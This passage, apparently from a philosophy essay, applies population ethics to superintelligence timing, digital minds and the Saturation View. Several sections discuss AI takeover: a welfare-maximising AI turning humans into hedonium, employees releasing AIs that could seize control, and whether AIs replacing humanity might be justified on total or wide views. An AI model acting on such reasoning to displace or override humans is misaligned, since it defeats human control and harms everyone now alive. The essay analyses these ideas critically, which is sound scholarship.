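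Other critics said that the analysis suits someone over 60 with cancer and no family better than it suits the young. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch. Under his formula, with the same risk and rate of progress, immediate launch is best for someone who expects to live 10 more years, while a wait of almost 15 years is best for someone who expects to live 60 more. Using an average remaining life expectancy of 40 years hides this disagreement. Bostrom suggests that giving priority to the worse off would favour an earlier launch, but this priority is a further moral assumption, and young people would bear much of the added risk.

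Critics also pointed out that parents want their children to have long and happy lives. Bostrom replies that young people care about their parents and grandparents too, so these wishes may roughly cancel out. That seems plausible for wishes about people already alive. But many people also want their families, or humanity, to continue after everyone now living has died, and no opposite wish cancels this one.

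Another objection starts from Bostrom's remark that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Hardly anyone would kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. If later generations matter at all, a 97% chance of extinction is even worse than killing 97% of people, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the model shows only which risks raise life expectancy, and that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance. The first reply is correct, but it makes the 97% figure of little use for deciding which risks are acceptable.

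Counting only existing people can also support much more spending on safety. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on longtermism, because it implies that we should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices. But they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, including AI disasters. For example, suppose a programme reduces by 0.1 percentage points the chance that everyone in a country of 300 million people dies. It saves 300,000 lives in expectation. If the government values preventing a death at $10 million, the programme is worth $3 trillion, counting only people who are already alive.

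This is compatible with Bostrom's calculation, because spending on safety need not delay superintelligence. In his basic model, if the risk starts at 50%, raising the yearly rate of safety progress from 5% to 20% increases life expectancy from about 770 years to about 1,060 and makes the best launch date earlier.

### Thomas's theory of the asymmetry

Counting only existing people is much simpler than accepting the asymmetry, but it gives no reason to avoid creating miserable people. Someone who accepts the asymmetry has to care about miserable future people, and almost any long future will contain some. Thomas developed a theory that can deal with such futures and with uncertainty about them.

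Thomas begins with a *mixed addition*, in which we can either create nobody or create Eve and Cain at welfare 10 and Abel at −1. If only complaints matter, we should create nobody, since only Abel would have one. The same reasoning would make it wrong to let humanity continue. He thinks instead that the good lives can justify creating Abel even though they can't make it obligatory.

In a *costly addition*, Adam exists whatever we do. He can exist alone at 10, or at 9 with Eve and Cain, who are also at 9. On what Thomas calls a *hard* view, we ought to choose Adam alone at 10, because good new lives can't justify a loss to someone who exists anyway. On a *soft* view, we may choose either. The hard view fits the common judgement that we should feed a starving child rather than create a happy one. But if Eve's good life can justify creating Abel with a bad one, it is puzzling that her life can't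 also justify a small loss to Adam. A drawback of the soft view is that it lets added lives offset harms, much as greedy neutrality does, although the soft view is about what we may do and greedy neutrality is about which outcome is better.

To extend these verdicts to uncertain choices, Thomas uses three principles, each of which says when two choices call for the same verdict:

- *Personwise Supervenience*: it makes no difference which events bring about a person's gains and losses, so long as their probabilities stay the same.
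- *Statewise Supervenience*: within each possible state of the world, it makes no difference who gains or loses, only how many people do and by how much.
- *Scale Invariance*: it makes no difference if we multiply the number of people affected in each way by the same factor.

He proves that, given these principles, what a theory implies in cases without uncertainty determines what it implies in cases with uncertainty (with a technical restriction on the probabilities). For example, if we ought to maximise total welfare when we know what will happen, we ought to maximise expected total welfare when we don't.

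The mixed addition creates Eve, Cain and Abel, two with lives at 10 and one with a life at −1. Suppose instead that a fair draw decides which of three people gets −1, while the other two get 10. By Statewise Supervenience, this is equivalent to the mixed addition, because two people get 10 and one gets −1 whatever the draw. Each person has a one-in-three chance of the bad life. By Personwise Supervenience, we can rearrange the chances so that either all three get −1 or all three get 10. By Scale Invariance, we can then replace the three with one person. So the mixed addition is equivalent to having a single child with a two-in-three chance of a life at 10 and a one-in-three chance of a life at −1. Anyone who thinks parents may take a chance like that should also allow the mixed addition.

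Thomas states four versions of his theory, according to whether they are hard or soft and whether they are narrow or wide. In a talk on the paper, he suggested that the wide, hard version is probably the most popular type. Suppose that option A contains at least as many people as option B. Some people exist in both, with total welfare *S*ᴬ in A and *S*ᴮ in B. A also contains *n*ᴬ other people with average welfare *a*, and B contains *n*ᴮ other people with average welfare *b*. The strength of our reason to choose A over B is

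(*S*ᴬ − *S*ᴮ) + *n*ᴮ(*a* − *b*) + (*n*ᴬ − *n*ᴮ)*a*

but the last term counts only if it is negative. We ought to choose A if the result is positive and B if it is negative, and may choose either if it is zero. The middle term gives us the reason to have Beth instead of Ann. The last term gives extra bad lives weight against A, but extra good lives no weight in its favour. Under uncertainty, we use expected totals and expected numbers of people, and each average becomes the expected total divided by the expected number.

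The theory can produce cycles when there are more than two options. Thomas compares Adam alone at 100, Adam and two others all at 105, and Adam at 95 with the other two at 125. The formula favours the second option over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third. To choose among them, he borrows a method from voting theory that rules out an option if a chain of reasons leads from it to another option, and the weakest link in that chain is stronger than the weakest link in any chain leading back. In this case, the method rules out only the second option. It gives usable advice, but we still need an account of how strong the reasons are.

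### Extinction, better futures and bad futures

Suppose a policy would cost each of the 8 billion people alive today one unit of welfare and would otherwise affect only later generations. The wide, hard formula gives these results:

| Later people without the policy | Later people with the policy | Reason for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁶ at welfare 50 | −8 billion |
| 10¹⁶ at welfare 10 | 10¹⁶ different people at 50 | About 4 × 10¹⁷ |
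| 10¹⁶ at welfare −10 | None | About 10¹⁷ |

In the first case, humanity dies out after everyone alive today has lived a full life, and we ought not to make even a small sacrifice to prevent this. (If extinction would kill people now alive, their losses count too.) On a soft view, we may make the sacrifice or not. All versions of the theory give us strong reason to prevent the bad future in the third case. The second case needs a wide view, as the choice between Ann and Beth did.

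Thomas considers a more realistic choice, in which the future will probably be great but might be empty or drab. We can leave things as they are, remove the risk of extinction, or turn the drab future into a great one. Either improvement would burden present people equally. If the drab future would contain many bad lives, as Thomas assumes, all four versions of his theory forbid leaving things as they are and permit improving the drab future. None requires removing the risk of extinction.

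One can therefore accept the asymmetry without accepting Bostrom's 2026 results. If a year's delay leads to 62 million deaths, and each is a loss of 100 units, the total loss is 6.2 billion units. On the wide, hard view, raising the average welfare of 10¹⁶ later people by a millionth of a unit would be enough to justify the delay, provided that it did not change their expected number. Bostrom's models also omit the possibility that a superintelligence would leave later people in misery or servitude, which would be an even stronger reason for caution.

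The verdict on a painless extinction will still seem wrong to many people. Thomas limits his theory to reasons of impartial beneficence, and allows that the continuation of humanity might matter in some other way. We might then be required to prevent extinction, though with far smaller sacrifices than the total view would require. That would explain why someone can think extinction is terrible without thinking that each missing happy life is a loss.

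### Being unsure which theory is right

A person might find the asymmetry more plausible than the total view but not be certain of it. One proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like other uncertainty. For each option, we multiply its value according to each theory by our credence in that theory (how likely we think it is to be true), add up the results, and choose the option with the highest sum. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows that, as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours the options that are best according to the total view and critical-level views, which put the neutral level above zero. This happens even if our credence in those theories is low.

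Suppose we have 99% credence that only existing people count and 1% credence in the total view. A year's delay would result in 62 million deaths and lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If only existing people count, the lower risk saves 8 million lives in expectation, so the delay leads to a net loss of 54 million lives. If the total view is true and 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, the delay saves about ten trillion lives in expectation. Weighted by our credences, the gain is about 100 billion lives and the loss is about 53 million, so we should delay. A credence of about 6 in a million in the total view would be enough to justify the delay.

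The calculation assumes that a life has the same value on both theories. In *Climate Matters*, Broome (2012) doubts that we can usually compare values across theories, which he likens to averaging a distance and a speed, which have different units. If a life counted 2,000 times as much on the theory about existing people as on the total view, we should not delay, and it is hard to see how we could find the right exchange rate.

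Another objection is that the method gives too much weight to theories that deal in enormous numbers. Someone who is almost sure that the total view is false would still have to act as if it were true whenever enough lives were at stake, and could even have to act on the Repugnant Conclusion. A small credence in critical-level views could instead favour extinction, if future people would have good lives that fall below the neutral level. To avoid these results, we could give each theory a share of influence that depends only on our credence in it, like parties in a parliament. But then we would need rules for bargaining between theories, and different rules could lead to different decisions about whether to launch.

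## Whether to create digital minds in vast numbers

People who survive the arrival of superintelligence may be able to create digital minds far faster than they can have children. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what would follow if these minds were conscious and had welfare. They use "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into welfare far more efficiently than a human, and think engineers could eventually build such beings in several ways.

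The simplest way to create many digital minds is to copy one. Once one exists, making another takes little more than hardware. Running costs could also be low, since a digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could think thousands of times faster than we do, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

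Digital minds might be happier than humans too. Boredom and habit dull human pleasures, but designers could leave out both. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments but can't gain as much from any single meal. Designers could remove this imbalance, though they could also build minds capable of worse misery than any human's.

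*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that copying, unlike the other ways of increasing welfare, does not make any one mind better at turning resources into welfare. It is unclear whether anyone would build conscious minds on a large scale. According to *Digital Minds*, the designs that produce consciousness may have little commercial value, but if there are incentives to build them, copying could make their numbers grow very quickly.

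A large population of digital minds would strain institutions that most people accept. If everyone received an equal basic income, for example, and digital minds counted as people, the payment might fall below what a human needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources:

| Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | How good it would be |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | Best for humans |
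| None | 100% | Best on the total view |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% of the best on the total view, and perhaps over 90% of the best for humans |

The last figure depends on digital minds making the world enormously richer. If total resources grew a millionfold, 0.01% of them would be 100 times what humans have now. It would be harder to make the arrangement last once digital minds outnumbered us and could take the human share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating minds that want to preserve the arrangement, and then ask whether it is wrong to engineer someone's consent in advance.

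### What a welfare-maximising AI would build

An AI whose objective was to maximise total welfare would have no reason to leave humans even 0.01% of the resources, unless we were useful to it. It might not make its digital minds very happy either. If the same resources could support either a billion minds at welfare 100 or a trillion at welfare 1, the AI would create the trillion, because total welfare would be one trillion rather than 100 billion. It would then be acting on the Repugnant Conclusion. If the resources could instead support a billion minds at welfare 10,000, the AI would prefer those, because its objective is to get as much welfare as possible from each unit of resources.

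The extreme case is hedonium, a hypothetical kind of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. It would contain no friendships, memories or projects unless these were the most efficient way to produce pleasure. An AI that valued only pleasure would try to turn everything it could reach, including humans, into hedonium.

Some supporters of the total view might accept this if the pleasure were real, but the AI could be wrong about whether it is. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness that are precise enough to apply to computers seem to count very simple systems as conscious. An AI that relied on a mistaken theory of this kind could fill galaxies with tiny circuits that feel nothing.

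Changing the objective may not help. An AI that maximised satisfied preferences could create minds that wanted only for at least fourteen stars to exist, Shulman and Bostrom's example of a preference that is trivially easy to satisfy. One that maximised average welfare might keep a few ecstatic minds and get rid of everyone else.

### What the asymmetry implies

If we accept the asymmetry, we have no duty to create happy digital minds, whether a billion or a trillion, and we wrong nobody if we create none. But we have strong reason not to create miserable digital minds, and copying would make it easy to repeat that wrong a billion times. Any digital minds that do exist have ordinary claims to decent treatment, whether or not anyone had a reason to create them.

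If we create super-beneficiaries, we might owe them resources that humans need, which can be a reason not to create such digital minds. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued along these lines against creating beings with greater moral status or capacity for welfare than ours. Someone can therefore refuse to create happy digital minds and still think it would be wrong to neglect them if they existed.

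In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that it would ban users who persistently abuse its models. Torres (2026) mentions the ban in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, while warning that concern for AI welfare could become a pretext for neglecting humans. The ban concerns how users treat existing models. A company could enforce such a ban whether it ran one copy of a model or a billion, so the ban does not settle whether to create more.

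### Benatar's case against creating anyone

Anyone who created a trillion digital minds would almost certainly create some miserable ones. Thomas's theory allows good lives to justify bad ones in such a mixture, but the philosopher David Benatar, in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), defends a much stricter view. He compares the pain and pleasure in a life with their absence if the person never exists:

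| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing is therefore better because it avoids pain, and the pleasure in a life is no advantage over never existing. He concludes that coming into existence harms everyone whose life contains any pain, and that we should stop having children, a position called antinatalism.

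A natural reply is that if an absent pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it, then an absent pain is not good either, because nobody is relieved. Benatar answers that his comparison explains the procreation asymmetry, but Frick's theory explains it without the comparison.

Benatar's comparison does not depend on biology, so it applies equally to artificial minds that can feel pain. He makes an exception for a life with no suffering at all, which he says would be neither a harm nor a benefit. This exception matters more for artificial minds than for humans, because engineers might be able to build minds that never suffer. His argument would allow such minds but give no reason to create them.

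Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, argues that Benatar's conclusion does not follow even if his comparison is right. Imagine three possibilities for a woman called Davina:

- She never exists
- She lives through two periods, both at welfare 1
- She lives through two periods, one at 5 and the other at −1

Benatar accepts that never existing is no better for Davina than the life without suffering. But the life with some suffering seems better than the painless one, because the extra happiness more than makes up for the pain. So never existing can't be better than the life with some suffering either. Southan observes in a *Summary* of the paper that Benatar is happy to accept antinatalism, so he doesn't need this argument to escape it. The problem for him comes from his own claim about painless lives.

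Mogensen makes the same argument about populations. Suppose we could create nobody, two minds at welfare level 1, or one mind at −1 and another at 5. The asymmetry of value implies that creating nobody is not better than creating the two minds at 1. Creating the minds at −1 and 5 seems better than creating the two at 1, so creating nobody is not better than that either. Under greedy neutrality, the good life can offset the bad one, so a future with some miserable people need not be worse than extinction.

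The price is giving up the principle that something bad plus something neutral is bad, and this affects more than antinatalism. Suppose 8 billion humans have a welfare of 100, and an AI could create a trillion digital minds while reducing our welfare to 50. Compare three outcomes:

- The humans have 100 and there are no digital minds
- The humans have 100 and the digital minds have 1
- The humans and the digital minds all have 50

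As in Broome's example of the man and the woman, the third outcome is better than the second and therefore not worse than the first, even though every human has lost half their welfare. If we accept the reasoning that answers Benatar, we cannot say that the AI made the world worse, though we could still say that it wronged the humans.

### Giving priority to suffering

Some supporters of suffering-focused views think nothing can outweigh the worst suffering, and others think it takes a great deal of happiness to do so. They give priority to preventing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Digital minds could make such suffering possible. For example, a company might run billions of copies of a mind that suffers as a by-product of its work, or hostile AIs might create victims to threaten one another.

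Suppose we could create a trillion digital minds, 99% with a welfare of 50 and 1% with a welfare of −50. The happy ones would add 49.5 trillion to total welfare and the miserable ones would subtract 0.5 trillion, so creating them is much better than creating nobody on the total view. If suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, the miserable ones subtract 50 trillion, and it would be slightly better to create nobody. Someone who gives suffering this much weight would worry less about whether humanity survives and more about what kind of future it would have.

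The main objection is that these views can imply that it would be better to destroy a happy world. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that if only suffering mattered, a ruler who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do it, because this would prevent all future suffering. Defenders can reply that killing violates people's rights, or that suffering has extra weight but not absolute priority. An appeal to rights explains why the ruler should not act, but not why it would be bad if everyone died painlessly in an accident. Giving suffering extra weight avoids the result only if the world contains enough happiness to outweigh the suffering, and our world might not contain enough if suffering counted 100 times as much as happiness.

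However, people can want to prevent s-risks without holding any of these views. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humanity can thrive without creating extremely miserable minds, and that avoiding such minds is very important on the total view too. They would make avoiding them part of any compromise, even if this left humans somewhat worse off.

### The Saturation View

The philosophers William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney have a different worry about a future full of digital minds, that all the minds might be the same. MacAskill sets out their proposal in Forethought's April 2026 draft *The Saturation View*.

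On almost all existing axiologies, the best use of fixed resources is to find the most efficient kind of happy life and repeat it as often as possible. Suppose three people live very different lives, at welfare 98, 99 and 100. It would be better if all three were at 100. According to the standard principle of Anonymity, only the number of people at each welfare level matters, so three copies of one life at 100 are as good as three different lives at 100, and therefore better than the original three lives. MacAskill thinks a varied world of excellent lives would be better than a world of copies, partly because few of us would choose to relive our best moment forever, even if we could never get bored.

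On the Saturation View, near-duplicates add less and less value. MacAskill imagines all possible kinds of experience as a landscape, with similar ones close together. Each good experience lights up a small area around it, and each area has a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences, minus a similar total for bad ones.

For a simple version, suppose there are only two kinds of experience, too different to light up each other's areas. If the total welfare of one kind is *x*, it contributes

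*x* / (*x* + 1)

With six units of welfare in one kind and none in the other, the world's value is about 0.86. With three units in each, it is 1.5. Two units in each would still give about 1.33, more than the first case, even though total welfare is lower. In the full theory, the limits are so high that a second copy of a blissful life is worth almost as much as the first, and diminishing returns matter only for huge numbers of copies.

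The theory can also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill assumes that barely good experiences can light up only a limited part of the landscape, so no number of them can make a world as good as the best ones. He defends this partly by arguing that some experiences, such as creative insight, are never barely good, but he admits that he also chose the structure to give attractive results. If the theory is about experiences rather than whole lives, he accepts a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which each life is barely worth living because great joys and great sufferings almost cancel out.

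On this view, copies are worth less than different lives, so it gives up Anonymity. It also gives up the Pareto principle, which says that when two outcomes contain the same people, one is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Thornley objects that nobody benefits from variety. Moving from a world of copies to a varied one would mean making some people's lives worse without making anyone's better.

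MacAskill, in a follow-up post also called *The Saturation View*, replies that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what these do for people. He adds that someone who chooses a varied life makes some moments less good for the sake of the whole, and that we might think of all lives as parts of one life. The first reply is fair, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that only welfare matters. The second is weaker, because a person who chooses a varied life lives all of it, while nobody lives all the lives in a varied world.

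A commenter on the post suggested that the problem may lie in our ideas of welfare. If a good life needs relationships with people unlike oneself, the most efficient thing to copy would be a whole community. Making many copies of an improved Earth seems less objectionable than making many copies of one mind.

Another objection is that the view makes the value of a new life depend on distant lives that it does not affect. If aliens in another galaxy have already lived trillions of lives like ours, ours are worth less. MacAskill answers that each experience lights up only a tiny area, so distant lives rarely matter unless they are near-copies in enormous numbers, in which case he thinks it reasonable that they matter. This is harder to accept if the universe is infinite, because every kind of experience might then already exist infinitely many times, and nothing we did could make the world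 better. His draft suggests using numbers that include infinitely small quantities, so that a good act could still add a tiny amount of value of that kind. But it seems odd that saving a child should add so little because of what happens in other galaxies.

MacAskill regards suffering as the biggest problem for his theory. If suffering, like happiness, has diminishing returns, then in a world that already contains enough of it, adding a vast amount more could be outweighed by one barely good life. If suffering has no limit but happiness does, we should be willing to give up almost any amount of happiness to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently bad future. He thinks any theory will have some very implausible implication here.

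The Saturation View can support creating digital minds. MacAskill says that even a future of joyful and varied human-like lives might have only a small fraction of the possible value if it contained no AI or alien-like lives.

### The dispute over AI companies

In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks brought these questions to a wider public with *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers. He argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, which would favour replacing humans with AIs if AIs could be much happier. He calls the 0.01% share a terrarium for humans. In his view, these people could be dangerous even if they don't want humans to go extinct, because they might accept a risk of extinction for the sake of a vast and happy AI population. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in charge, utilitarian employees might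 release AIs that could take over. He thinks the US government may eventually need to keep such people from influencing AI development.

The argument about total utilitarianism is sound within its limits, but the evidence about AI companies is weak. Hendrycks relies largely on the companies' personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but many of its members are not total utilitarians. He also cites a claim that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior, but this is the researcher Andrew Critch's own estimate, not a survey result.

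One reply in an online discussion of the essay, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, was that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction. Another was that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might have no welfare, or might suffer. A third was that an AI with the wrong goals would pursue those goals rather than anyone's welfare, so even someone who wanted happy AIs to inherit the universe should want safety research to succeed first. Somebody answered that such an AI might still do well at making itself happy.

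Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which gives more weight to the welfare of those we are more closely connected to. Critics in the same discussion worried that this could justify favouring one's own sex or race, though Hendrycks denies that it supports racism.

Rejecting total utilitarianism would not be enough to avoid Hendrycks's problem. Suppose AIs could replace humanity. Each of the 8 billion people alive would lose 50 units of welfare, but 10¹⁶ AIs at welfare 100 would exist instead of 10¹⁶ human descendants at welfare 50. On the wide versions of Thomas's theory, the loss is 400 billion units and the gain is 5 × 10¹⁷, over a million times as much. These versions include the asymmetry but treat this choice like the one between Ann and Beth. To oppose the replacement, we would need a narrow view or some further principle, such as a right not to be killed.

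The possibility of happy AIs also complicates the case for delay. In his 2003 argument, Bostrom treats extinction as the loss of almost all future value. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would cause such a loss, but AIs that killed everyone might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. Suppose again that a year's delay leads to 62 million deaths and lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If an AI civilisation would be exactly as good as ours, the delay only saves an expected 8 million existing people from dying in a takeover, so the delay is worse on the total view.

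But a small difference in value between an AI civilisation and ours could reverse this result. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, and an AI civilisation would be worse than ours by more than about 5 parts in a million, the total view favours delay again. If it would be better than ours, the total view opposes delay even more strongly. We don't know which is true, but there is some reason to expect it to be worse. AIs that took over against our wishes would have goals that nobody intended, and these might not include anyone's welfare. If people waited and kept control, they could still create digital minds later, when they knew more about which systems can feel anything.
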